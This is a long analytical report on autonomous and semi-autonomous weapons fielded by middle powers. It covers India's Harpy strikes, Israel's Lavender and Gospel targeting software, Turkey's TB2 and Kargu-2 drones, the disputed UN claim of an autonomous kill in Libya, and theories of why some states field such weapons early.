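India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025 is a better candidate for autonomous use, because India reportedly launched Harpys, which normally pick their own targets when sent to search for radars. On 8 May it attacked radars and air-defence systems at about eleven military sites with Harpys and Harops, probably using target drones as decoys, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*. But newer Harpys may carry the data link, and no public account establishes which mode India used.

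The results are also disputed. India's Press Information Bureau announced that the loitering munitions had each found and destroyed valuable targets, including radars. Asia News Network's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* reported the Pakistani army's claim to have shot down 25 of them. According to the Australian air force, India apparently damaged at least one system, in Lahore. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* described the share of launches that knocked out a system as "almost negligible", based on public data, and predicted that both sides would turn to long-range missiles for this task. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, but India's claim that each munition destroyed a target is the hardest to believe.

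Israel has used many drones in its recent wars, but nearly all the public detail concerns remotely piloted aircraft. In June 2025 it sent armed drones to strike in Iran for the first time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that they stayed over parts of the country throughout the twelve-day campaign and hit mobile missile launchers, sometimes shortly before these could fire. Ganot, who interviewed the officer in charge of the drone force, describes operators carrying out the strikes from control stations, which means a human was in the loop.

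Israel also attacked from inside Iran. *How Iran's air defense systems were defeated so quickly* (Gunn, 2025) explains that forces on the ground struck air defences in the first hours. Iranian state media later showed a one-way attack drone beside manufacturing equipment. The drone was probably assembled in Iran, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's collection *Iran-Israel conflict June 2025* (2025). How such drones found their targets is not public.

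Even less is known about the war that began on 28 February 2026. RUSI's commentary notes that reports of Israeli drone use have been elusive, apart from an admission on 20 March that Iran had downed more than a dozen. Investigators have documented one unfamiliar weapon, which the press often calls a drone. Mick F. (2026), in *Unidentified Israeli Munition Documented in Lebanon, Gaza & Iran*, traced its remains from late 2024 to March 2026. The weapon has hit individual rooms, and two struck about 30 centimetres apart at a school in Gaza. He thinks it is probably satellite-guided and compares it to a small cruise missile. Such precision fits a weapon sent to a location chosen in advance better than one that searches for its own target.

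### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli systems that have caused the most alarm in Gaza are software. *The Middle East's AI Warfare Laboratory* (Wehrey and Bonney, 2025) reports that the army had already used AI to process intelligence and find targets in the fighting of 2021, and did so on a far larger scale after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants.

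+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Some of its sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The sources put the error rate at around 10 per cent. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a suspect entered a given place, often the family home, and aircraft then dropped unguided bombs on it. UN experts warned of "lowered human due diligence" in avoiding civilian deaths.

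The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less over how officers used it, since the army could have had such a rule even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each check.

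Both programs are decision-support software rather than autonomous weapons, because a person approves each target. The Harpy counts as autonomous because it can attack without that approval. The definition depends on who makes the decision, however hard that decision is. Yet recognising a radar by its signal is far easier than judging from phone records and contacts whether a man is a fighter, and a mistake about the man can kill his family too. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to Lavender. To cover it, negotiators would also have to set rules on how much time and information an officer needs before approving a strike.

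## Armed drones and strike drones: Turkey

Turkey's best-known weapon, the Bayraktar TB2 armed drone, matters because it has been widely sold and used in combat. Its crew picks each target, so it is less autonomous than the Harpy, which Israel was selling a generation earlier. Turkey also makes a much smaller weapon, the Kargu-2, which may have attacked people in Libya in 2020 without a human picking the targets. The Kargu-2 is famous mostly because of one paragraph in a UN document.

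### Why Turkey built its own drones

Turkey's first drones came from abroad and carried no weapons. From 1993 its armed forces used nearly two dozen American GNAT 750s to watch the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984. Turkey bought ten Israeli Heron surveillance drones in 2010. Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports*, a 2023 commentary from an organisation that studies armed conflicts, attributes Turkey's push to build its own drones to the fight against the PKK and to foreign arms sanctions.

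Surveillance drones could follow PKK fighters through the mountains but could not strike them, so Turkey often had to wait for a jet to arrive. Turkey asked to buy armed American Predators and Reapers, which could do both, but Congress would not agree. From 2011 the United States instead flew its own unarmed Predators from a Turkish base and shared the footage. That December, Turkish jets bombed a group near the village of Uludere after drone footage led commanders to mistake it for the PKK. The strike killed 34 villagers who were smuggling fuel from Iraq, and it is unlikely to have helped Turkey's case in Congress.

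Turkey's drone industry predates the American refusal. Baykar, a family firm that once made car parts, had been developing drones since 2000, and in 2004 the state procurement agency offered large contracts to private firms for the first time. One of the two brothers who run Baykar is President Erdoğan's son-in-law. According to EurAsian Times, the government commissioned the TB2 in 2011 from a joint venture between Baykar and another Turkish company, Kale. The refusal probably had more effect on what the army wanted from the industry, since buying a Turkish drone was now the obvious way to get an armed one.

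State backing also gave Turkey many local suppliers. An industry representative told Crisis Group that the agency often requires drone makers to pass 60 to 80 per cent of a contract's value to Turkish subcontractors, and that some 2,000 small and medium-sized firms make parts. But Stein (2026), in *Low-tech cash cows and high-tech bottlenecks*, found that some components depend on a single firm whose failure would stop production.

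The TB2 entered service in 2014 and was striking the PKK within about two years. The PKK had few weapons that could reach an aircraft several kilometres up, so Turkish crews learned to use the drone while it faced little risk of being shot down.

### What the TB2 does and what its crew decides

The TB2 can taxi, take off, follow a programmed route, circle over an area and land without anyone steering it. If it loses its radio link, it can fly home by itself. All of this is navigation, and airliners can do much of it automatically too.

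The TB2's crew, usually a pilot, a camera operator and a commander, sit in a ground station. The camera operator searches the video for a target and holds a laser on it. When the crew decide to strike, they release a small guided munition, which steers itself only towards the spot the operator is marking with the laser. Jamming the link between aircraft and crew therefore stops the TB2 from attacking, although it would not stop a Harpy from diving at a radar.

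Having a human decide on every strike does not ensure that the decisions are careful. Crisis Group recounts a drone strike in north-western Nigeria in December 2023 that killed at least 85 civilians at a religious gathering. The military had acted on a tip that the crowd was preparing a terrorist attack. Some reports described the drone as Turkish, though nobody had verified this. Any remotely flown drone could have carried out the same strike on the same tip.

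### The Canadian camera

A TB2's crew choose targets through its camera, so without one the drone can fly but cannot attack. For years Wescam, a company in Ontario, supplied the camera. Canada suspended the exports in October 2020, when Azerbaijan was using TB2s with Wescam cameras in the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh. In April 2021 it cancelled the permits after concluding that Turkey had broken its assurances about where the equipment would go. Crisis Group dates the ban to the 2020 suspension, and EurAsian Times dates it to the 2021 cancellation.

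The ban came too late to affect the war that prompted it, since Azerbaijan already had its drones. It also did not stop production, because Aselsan, a large Turkish defence electronics company, supplied a camera of its own. Baykar could build more than 200 TB2s a year by September 2022 and had built over 500 by the end of 2023. The ban probably still set Turkey back somewhat, because developing a replacement takes money and engineers, and early versions of the Turkish camera were reportedly heavier than the Canadian one. Canada sent Wescam cameras to Ukraine for Ukrainian drones in 2022, and in 2024 it began considering permits for Turkey again.

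### How TB2s fared against air defences

Videos from four wars made the TB2 famous. An industry representative told Crisis Group that "no fancy PR campaign could have had that impact". But the footage comes from the drone's own camera, so it shows successful strikes and cuts out when a missile hits the drone. Judging how well the TB2 survives therefore requires looking at the weapons used against it.

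Libya is the most useful case because the same drone was used against the same air-defence system twice, with opposite results. Turkey supplied TB2s to the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, which was fighting Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled the east. Haftar had Pantsir S-1s from the United Arab Emirates, which are Russian-made vehicles that carry guns and short-range missiles. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that the Pantsirs "easily destroyed" the government's TB2s in the air. Haftar's forces could also hit them on the ground at Tripoli and Misrata airports.

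Then, in early 2020, Turkey sent much more than drones, in breach of the embargo. It stationed frigates with air-defence missiles off the coast, put Hawk missiles around the two airports, and supplied anti-aircraft guns, howitzers and a jamming system called Koral. Turkish officers helped plan operations. With this protection the drones flew again, and by the panel's account they and the loitering munitions became "a highly effective combination" against the Pantsirs. By July the front had moved from Tripoli to Sirte. It stopped there after Russia had sent fighter jets, along with Pantsirs crewed by Russian private military contractors. The panel described a new stand-off.

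The drone had hardly changed between the two phases. The panel considered the whole package of Turkish technology decisive, so Libya is weak evidence for what a buyer would get from a few TB2s alone.

In February 2020 an air strike killed more than thirty Turkish soldiers in Idlib, Syria, and Turkey responded with drone attacks on Syrian government forces. Its TB2s had impressive success against Syrian crews whose radars Turkey was jamming, but they did not beat Russia's own defences. Russia had powerful missiles in Syria but apparently did not fire them at Turkey's drones, and it agreed a ceasefire with Turkey within days. A Turkish analyst was therefore being generous in telling Crisis Group that the campaign showed buyers the TB2 could work "even when Russia has air superiority".

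Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh relied largely on ageing Soviet air defences, many of which could barely reach a TB2 at its usual height. Azerbaijan could also attack these defences with Israeli loitering munitions.

Ukraine began receiving TB2s from Turkey in 2019 and used them against a great power when Russia invaded in February 2022. They hit tanks, supply trucks and several air-defence vehicles while Russian columns were strung out along the roads and their air defences were often on the move and poorly coordinated. By the summer Russia had built overlapping defences and jamming along a settled front, and Ukraine had largely stopped using TB2s for strikes there. Open-source researchers have confirmed the loss of about two dozen. Ukraine still used TB2s for surveillance from a safer distance, and in 2025 its navy published videos of them hitting small Russian boats on the Black Sea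 coast, where defences had thinned.

The TB2 is slow and shows up well on radar, so it was always likely to struggle against working air defences. Its defenders reasonably point to its price. It costs around $5 million, against an estimated $20 million for an American Reaper, so a buyer can afford to risk it, and losing one may be a good trade if it destroys a missile launcher first. Ukraine, with a fleet of a few dozen, could accept that trade for a few weeks but not for years.

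Most buyers do not face Russia, however. Many African governments want the TB2 to fight insurgents who have no radar, so its record against the PKK is a better guide for them than its record in Ukraine. For these buyers, the early enthusiasm was about right. It was a mistake to conclude from the videos that cheap drones had made air defences obsolete, because several of the videos came from places where another weapon had disabled the defences first.

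### The Kargu-2 and the UN panel's claim

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter loitering munition that a soldier can carry. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, sells it with both manual and autonomous modes and has advertised image recognition that can tell people from vehicles.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya mentioned the Kargu-2 in a few lines of a 548-page report. The panel wrote that after the Tripoli government launched an offensive on 27 March 2020, Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

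The panel's use of "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone attacked any particular convoy. The panel gave no date for an attack and mentioned no deaths from one; the phrase "significant casualties" appears in its description of the Pantsirs. "Programmed to attack" without a link to an operator could equally describe what the weapon was able to do or what it did. "Remotely engaged" would be an odd phrase for an attack with no operator.

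The date of the attack is also uncertain. Most news stories placed it in March 2020, apparently because the offensive began then. The panel recorded the Kargu-2's arrival in Libya as an embargo violation that it identified on 27 May. The weapon could have arrived earlier, but nothing shows that it was there in March.

The same list includes another loitering munition on the government's side, the Israeli Harpy, which the panel identified on 6 April. The phrase "fire, forget and find" fits the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, and Haftar's Pantsirs use radar. A Harpy could not have found retreating men or trucks, so it cannot account for the whole passage. But some of what the panel wrote about autonomous weapons in Libya may fit the Harpy better than the newer Turkish quadcopter.

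The panel did not publish the evidence behind its statement about the drones' programming. Theatrum Belli, a French military site, pointed out that the experts had worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, relying on testimony and social media. Without equipment to pick up the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how they could have known that the drones were flying without a link to an operator.

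### The denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that a Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator presses a button, and that the operator can cancel until the drone strikes. He said the software navigates and distinguishes people, animals and vehicles, but of autonomous attack he said "we are not there yet," as EurAsian Times relayed. The trade press also reported the denial, including Shephard Media in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's procurement agency, rejected the claim on different grounds, arguing in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish army's procedure for giving the final order left no room for an autonomous attack.

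The most informative denial came from anonymous Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times. They said the drones flew to the target area by themselves and operators on the ground then decided each strike. That account is plausible, but it comes from one side of the argument and nobody outside has confirmed it.

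Güleryüz's account is harder to reconcile with his company's marketing, which offered buyers an autonomous mode. Samsung had a similar problem with the SGR-A1, but it never advertised a gun that fired by itself. Arms companies gain from promising autonomy to customers and from denying it to journalists, so neither the marketing nor the denials deserve much weight alone. The denials and the UN claim may both be true if the Kargu-2 could attack without a link to an operator but the crews in Libya never let it do so.

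### How a possibility became a first kill

The UN published the report in March 2021, but the passage drew little attention until late May, when the writers David Hambling and Zachary Kallenborn wrote about it. Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if anyone had been killed in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon being used to kill.

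News coverage soon began to drop this condition. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) kept an "if confirmed", but opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers. An NPR story on 1 June said that the UN had not explicitly reported any deaths. Connecticut Public (2021) still ran it under a headline about a first battlefield killing, while WRVO (2021) ran the same text under a headline that mentioned no killing. Business Insider's headline said a "rogue killer drone" had hunted down a human target "without being instructed to". By 2022 Military Africa was reporting, without qualification, that the drone had killed a person in Libya on its own.

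Some of the careful coverage also made mistakes. The Verge published a sceptical review, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the ICRC. The review correctly said that the UN had not established that an autonomous attack on people had taken place. But it took the "significant casualties" to be losses among Haftar's forces, which makes the passage sound much more like a report of deaths than it is.

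Kallenborn told George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the Kargu-2 could attack people autonomously, but he never claimed to know whether an operator in Libya had chosen to let it do so. He told The Verge that the answer might never be known, because a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one flown by a person. Video of the strike would not settle the question, and wreckage would do so only if someone recovered the drone's settings. Jack McDonald of King's College London added that howitzers and long-range missiles were hitting the same forces, so even a known death toll could not be attributed to one weapon.

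More than five years later, whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya is about as uncertain as when Kallenborn wrote about it. Turkey has confirmed only that the weapon was there, and nobody has published evidence of which mode the crews used. Judged by what crews actually did, the Kargu-2 has an autonomous mode but no confirmed autonomous attack. The UN negotiators' wording is based on what a system can do, so it would probably cover the Kargu-2 whatever happened in Libya.

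Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at Exeter, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate over whether an autonomous weapon had killed someone for the first time was a distraction. Unlike the Harpy, the Kargu-2 is designed to attack people, so the main legal question is whether it can recognise those it may not attack. An army could avoid much of the risk to civilians by using it only where there are none, but that would not protect soldiers who are unconscious, badly hurt or trying to surrender, who are common in a retreating army. Software might detect a soldier throwing away his rifle, but a wounded soldier may be unable to do that. Nasu suggests that a commander who used the weapon knowing it could not spare such people might in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which is a war crime.

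Nasu opposes a treaty banning these weapons and thinks existing law can handle them if commanders restrict where the weapons operate. His own example is difficult for that view because no limit on area or time would remove the wounded from a retreating column.

### Swarms, interceptors and an uncrewed jet

Turkish companies now advertise much more autonomy than they did in 2020, and outsiders can check little of it. In July 2025 STM (2025) released a video of six Kargu drones taking off together and flying in formation. STM says the drones detected a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, then divided the targets. Three with anti-personnel warheads dived at the soldiers, and three with armour-piercing warheads dived at the vehicle. The company also says each drone can make "its own decisions" without a central controller, so the swarm can continue if it loses one.

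If all of that is accurate, the drones matched warheads to targets by themselves, which is more than the Kargu-2 has been shown to do in any war. But the company also calls the targets "designated", without explaining who designated them or whether a person approved the dives. Hitting stationary targets in a staged test is also far easier than hitting targets on a battlefield. Analysts who examined swarms from several countries found that many were remote-controlled or followed a preprogrammed plan.

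Baykar's Kızılelma is a jet-powered uncrewed fighter that first flew in December 2022. It is partly an answer to the TB2's weakness, because a fast jet with a smaller radar signature should be harder to shoot down. In November 2025 Baykar announced that a Kızılelma had tracked a jet-powered target drone with its own radar and destroyed it with a Turkish air-to-air missile. The test was an advance in what the aircraft can attack, but it does not show who authorised the shot, and the target did not fight back. A month later Baykar announced that two Kızılelmas had flown in close formation autonomously, which is a harder navigation task than the TB2's landings.

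Independent assessments of Turkey's high-end aircraft are less optimistic than Baykar's announcements. Stein wrote in June 2026 that Turkish firms still had to turn single prototypes into certified aircraft with a safety record, and that jet engines were one of the bottlenecks. The Kızılelma prototypes flew with Ukrainian engines. Whatever the Kızılelma can do in a test, it has far less flight experience than the TB2, which has logged 750,000 hours.

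In May 2026, STM showed its TUNGA-X interceptor drone at an Istanbul arms fair. It is meant to find cheap attack drones and ram or destroy them. The OECD's *AI-Powered TUNGA-X Interceptor Drone Unveiled in Turkey* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, lists it as a possible future danger. The TUNGA-X is arguably the least troubling of the new designs, since its targets are machines that arrive too fast for a person to approve each interception.

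STM has fitted a newer version of the Kargu with a seeker that homes in on radio signals, so that it can find the people flying small attack drones. The company calls this version "fully autonomous", but reports that in its field test the drone dived at a pilot's position "under operator control". It does not explain how the two descriptions fit together. The Harpy uses the same method in principle, but it targets only radars. Limiting the new Kargu to military targets is harder, because civilians also use drone controllers, for example to film weddings.

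## Why these states field such weapons early

Middle powers came late to most kinds of automated weapon. SIPRI traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented during the Second World War. The Soviet Union introduced the S-75 missile system in 1957. By the mid-1980s the US Navy had the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically detects and shoots down incoming missiles, and Aegis, a combat system with a fully automatic mode for the same purpose. The US Army had Patriot missile batteries. The Soviet navy's counterpart to the Phalanx, the AK-630M, entered service in 1979 after sixteen years of development (Watts and Bode, 2021, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*).

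Great powers also had weapons that wait or search for a target. The American CAPTOR mine of the late 1970s sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when its sensors picked up a submarine. A 1980s version of the Tomahawk missile flew to a stretch of sea and searched it for ships.

Invention, one of the five senses in which a state can be ahead, therefore belongs mostly to the great powers, with sentry guns the main exception. The great powers also make the widest range of automatic air defences, with eleven American models and eight Russian ones in SIPRI's data. The record of who is ahead in combat use is mixed. The United States was carrying out strikes with armed drones in Afghanistan in 2001, thirteen years before the TB2 entered service.

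The middle powers' lead is clearer in fielding and exports, and only for certain weapons. SIPRI found four loitering munitions in service in 2017 that could find and attack targets without help after launch, and all four were Israeli. The United States pioneered active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, but had not fielded any by 2017. Israel had by then put its Trophy system on Merkava tanks. It reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014 than in Lebanon in 2006, though Hezbollah, its enemy in Lebanon, was better armed than Hamas.

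Turkey was hardly an early producer of such weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) lists it with China and Russia among the newer producers, after the earlier leaders: the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel. Turkey's lead is in selling a cheap armed drone that buyers had seen work.

Israel leads partly because Germany, Britain and the United States, which all started work on weapons like the Harpy in the early 1990s, later gave up. SIPRI attributes this to cost, technical trouble and the controversy over letting a weapon choose its targets. The US Air Force reportedly did not want a weapon it could not control at all times. Britain did still field the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and pick one itself. But these three richer countries left the market for radar-hunting munitions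 to Israel, so we need to explain why Israel carried on as well as why it began.

### Danger, fighting and manpower

The most obvious explanation is a dangerous neighbour. A government that expects an attack will pay for unproven weapons, and its officers know what they need those weapons to do. Israel, the best example, spent much of the two decades after its heavy losses in 1973 working on drones, decoys and finally the Harpy. In *How to become a first mover*, Weiss (2017) traced drone development in Israel and the United States from the 1970s and concluded that security threats first made states interested in drones, but that states also needed the capacity to build them.

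Threats alone do not explain early adoption, because many states face them and few build such weapons. Over Vietnam, American pilots had met the same Soviet-made missiles that Israel faced, and Weiss notes that the American drone effort was bigger than all of Israel's combined. South Korea has faced a threat from North Korea since 1953 but had no sentry gun until 2006.

Regular fighting may matter more than the level of threat a state faces. An army at war can test an unfinished drone in combat and learn its faults within weeks. Israel flew drones over Lebanon in 1982, and Turkish crews had years of practice against the PKK. South Korea placed its sentry guns on a border with little fighting, so its army had few chances to learn whether it needed them. That could be why the guns never got past a trial.

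South Korean officials now say they are automating the border because soldiers are scarce. A machine that does a guard's job frees the guard. But when Samsung showed the SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2006, South Korea had well over 600,000 people in uniform, and the steep fall came more than a decade later. The shortage therefore explains the robots the army is buying today much better than it explains the gun. It does not explain Turkey's early adoption at all, because Turkey has one of the largest armies in NATO.

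Drones may not greatly reduce the number of personnel an army needs. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, estimate that a high-end drone such as the Reaper requires 300 to 600 highly skilled people on the ground, in communications, computing and software. A TB2 needs far fewer, but they are technicians and analysts, whom armies find harder to recruit than sentries.

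Governments may also field these weapons early to avoid casualties. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012) argues that democracies are especially drawn to uncrewed weapons because such weapons could let them fight with few losses of their own. This argument fits Israel, where a pilot's capture can become a national crisis that lasts for years. It fits Turkey less well, because its drone programme flourished while the country was becoming less democratic.

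### Suppliers and customers

When foreign suppliers refuse to sell to a state, the likeliest effect is to speed up a weapons programme that already exists and guarantee it a customer. Turkey, which could not get American Predators and later lost its Canadian cameras, is the best case for the view that refusals push states to build their own weapons. But its drone industry was older than either refusal, and without that industry Turkey would probably have gone to another seller, as several Arab governments did when they could not get armed drones from Washington and bought Chinese ones. Foreign help matters as much as refusal. Weiss lists technology transfers between governments among the main sources of progress in drones, and Israel's first drones were American. South Korea, as an American ally, could buy most of what it wanted, and no refusal is known to have prompted it to build its sentry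 guns.

Developing a munition costs about the same whether the army at home buys fifty or five thousand, so a company in a small country has to find buyers abroad or choose products that are cheap to develop. Loitering munitions and sentry guns suit such companies because they need no crew, cockpit or long runway. DODAAM's best-documented customers, for example, are foreign. But most countries have small home markets, and very few make weapons like these. The need to export affects only firms that can already build something to sell, so it explains why they sell abroad better than why they began. Baykar, for instance, got its start with Turkey's own forces, which are large.

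### Firms, prestige and pilots

In a small country, engineers, officers and officials often know one another. Many Israeli engineers served in the army and return every year as reservists, so a complaint from a unit can reach a design team quickly. Baykar had a different kind of access through its family link to President Erdoğan.

Close ties between arms firms and the military can also shut people out. Abraham Karem, an engineer at IAI, left to start his own drone company in the 1970s and found that the defence ministry had little reason to buy from a rival to the state firm. He moved to California, where his designs led to the GNAT 750, which Turkey flew against the PKK, and later to the Predator, the best-known armed drone in the world. Israel's close ties may well have helped it build the Harpy, but they also contributed to Karem's departure. Closeness is also hard to measure. American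 arms companies hire many retired generals, for example, but people don't treat that as a reason to expect loitering munitions.

Dumanlar (2025) argues in *The New Arms Race* that Turkey, India and South Korea make and export weapons partly for prestige, to be seen as powers that depend on nobody. This is an opinion essay, and its evidence is mostly that these states export a lot of weapons. Turkey does treat its drones as national symbols, and Erdoğan has shown them off at rallies. But the pride seems to have followed the victories in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, which came years after Turkey decided to build the drones. Governments looking for prestige have usually wanted fighter jets and warships, and South Korea and Turkey are both spending far more on developing crewed fighters than either spent on the weapons described here.

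Those crewed aircraft have defenders in the armed services. Pilots tend to run air forces, and drones compete with fighters for money and promotions. Weiss found that disputes over who would gain or lose, along with the weapons already in service, held back drones in Israel and the United States until supporters overcame these obstacles. He quotes the writer Richard Whittle's judgement that "no large constituency for drones ever developed" in the American military after Vietnam. On this view, a smaller force can adopt drones faster because fewer careers are at stake.

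Israel's record gives this only partial support. Its air force is run by pilots too, and Gilli and Gilli write that Israel's armed forces learned to use drones fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006, more than thirty years after forming their first drone squadron. American officers also had a reasonable case for passing up a weapon like the Harpy, because they already had fast anti-radar missiles and were getting stealth aircraft. Israel had far fewer aircraft to lose and may have needed such a weapon.

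### Two hurdles: money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz combined several of these causes into "adoption-capacity theory" in a 2010 book. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs the money to buy or build it and armed forces able to change how they recruit, train or fight.

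How far a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. If it is expensive but fits easily into existing forces, rich states adopt it and keep their lead. If it is cheap but requires major reorganisation, newcomers may do better than established powers, which have more habits to unlearn. Aircraft carriers are expensive and demand major organisational change, and very few navies have mastered them. Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, which costs almost nothing but which older terrorist groups, with settled ways of operating, were slow to adopt. States that cannot meet the cost or make the changes look for alternatives, such as relying on an ally.

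When weapons are cheap, cost is barely an obstacle, and the theory predicts that adoption depends on whether armed forces can make the organisational changes required. A loitering munition requires few, because a unit that already fires missiles at radars can fire a Harpy at them. A sentry gun takes over a guard's post. Such weapons should spread quickly, and the state that built them first should not stay ahead for long. Armed drones require more changes, since the armed forces must train crews, employ analysts and settle which service owns the aircraft. One would expect many countries to buy them but only some to use them well.

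Adoption-capacity theory predicts that weapons will spread widely if they are cheap and need little reorganisation. Loitering munitions fit this prediction, with companies in as many as 24 countries making them by 2023. Sentry guns also meet these conditions, but SIPRI found only four countries that had them. Most governments seem to have had no use for them, since few borders are as empty as the Korean one. The theory describes which states are able to adopt a weapon, so it can be wrong about weapons that few states want. It is also mainly about states that follow others. Weiss notes that scholars have explained how states copy a proven weapon much better than how a state comes to be first.

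The organisational hurdle is also hard to measure. *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, Wyatt's doctoral thesis on Southeast Asia, uses three measures: what an armed force regards as its critical task, how much it invests in experiments, and how old it is. It also considers the threats a state faces and how its public would react. Gilli and Gilli dispute the use of age in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholarship. They think size is a better guide to flexibility in the case of terrorist groups. Age does not separate early from late adopters among the states here either. Israel's forces date from 1948 and moved early, but Japan's date from 1954 and moved late, and the Turkish army is far older than both.

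### What the data on drones show

Case histories like these are easy to cherry-pick. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) instead compiled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones across countries and tested whether states' interests, such as the threats they faced, or their capacity better explained which countries had drones. They distinguished between seeking drones at all, developing armed ones and obtaining the most sophisticated models.

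Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, though threats alone could not explain the pattern. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that each has its own incentives. An autocrat, for example, has to trust fewer people with a drone than with a squadron of pilots. This finding may not be stable, since Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, found no significant effect of regime type up to 2010 and an advantage for non-democracies afterwards. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated drones.

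These results fit Israel, South Korea and Turkey, which all have enemies and the engineers to build such weapons. They fit Taiwan just as well, although it was late to field them. Data on which countries have drones does not show which countries led, and a country that bought a Chinese drone may look much like one that spent twenty years building its own.

In their journal article *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), Gilli and Gilli challenge the assumption that military hardware spreads quickly in a globalised world, and doubt that capable drones spread easily. They argue that drones take skill to operate, and that even the United States, which has the most experience with them, blamed human error for 40 per cent of its drone crashes. Drones also depend on people to interpret their data and on a supporting network. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Global Hawk surveillance drone flew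 3 per cent of surveillance missions but helped to find and destroy 40 per cent of Iraq's tanks, because satellites carried its pictures, command centres processed them and jets attacked the targets. A military communications satellite programme alone costs billions of dollars. Gilli and Gilli concluded that drone strikes would not proliferate and that drones would not redistribute military power.

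The forecast about drone strikes was wrong. Dozens of countries now have armed drones, and several poor ones have used them in war. Gilli and Gilli used the Reaper and Global Hawk as their standard, but a TB2 crew can work from a ground station within radio range, without satellites. Buyers were content with a much less capable aircraft than the Americans had.

The argument has held up better on what drones achieve. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones remain vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need other forces to support them. That fits the TB2's two campaigns in Libya, which had very different outcomes. The dispute with Horowitz is mainly over how much simpler drones are worth, since both sides think the most advanced ones are hard to get. The simpler drones were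 the opportunity for middle powers, which could build them without an American-sized network and sell them to customers who also lacked one.

### Six states compared

A fair test of these causes has to include states that were under similar pressure but moved later, such as Taiwan, Japan and Greece. All three are wealthy enough, fear a neighbour, and were willing to trust automation in other forms. Japan was the first foreign navy to operate Aegis, and Watts and Bode list Greece as a user of the Crotale, a French air-defence system that automates everything from detecting a target to tracking it. The entries in the table are rough judgements about the years before each state acted, or might have.

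| State | Serious danger | Regular fighting | Refused by suppliers | Short of soldiers | Firms selling arms abroad | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Harpy in service by the early 1990s |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Rarely | Not yet | Yes | SGR-A1 shown in 2006 |
| Turkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | TB2 in service in 2014 |
| Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes, by most countries | Increasingly | Very few | Displayed a Harpy-like munition in the late 2010s |
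| Japan | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Bought abroad; made drones a priority in 2022 |
| Greece | Yes | No | No | Not acutely | Few | Mostly bought or leased abroad |

Every state in the table faces danger, so danger cannot explain why some fielded these weapons earlier than others. A shortage of soldiers does not explain it either. Taiwan is the hardest case for the theory that states become inventive when others refuse to sell them weapons. Most governments will not sell it major weapons, and it has excellent electronics firms, yet its radar-hunting munition appeared about 25 years after Israel's.

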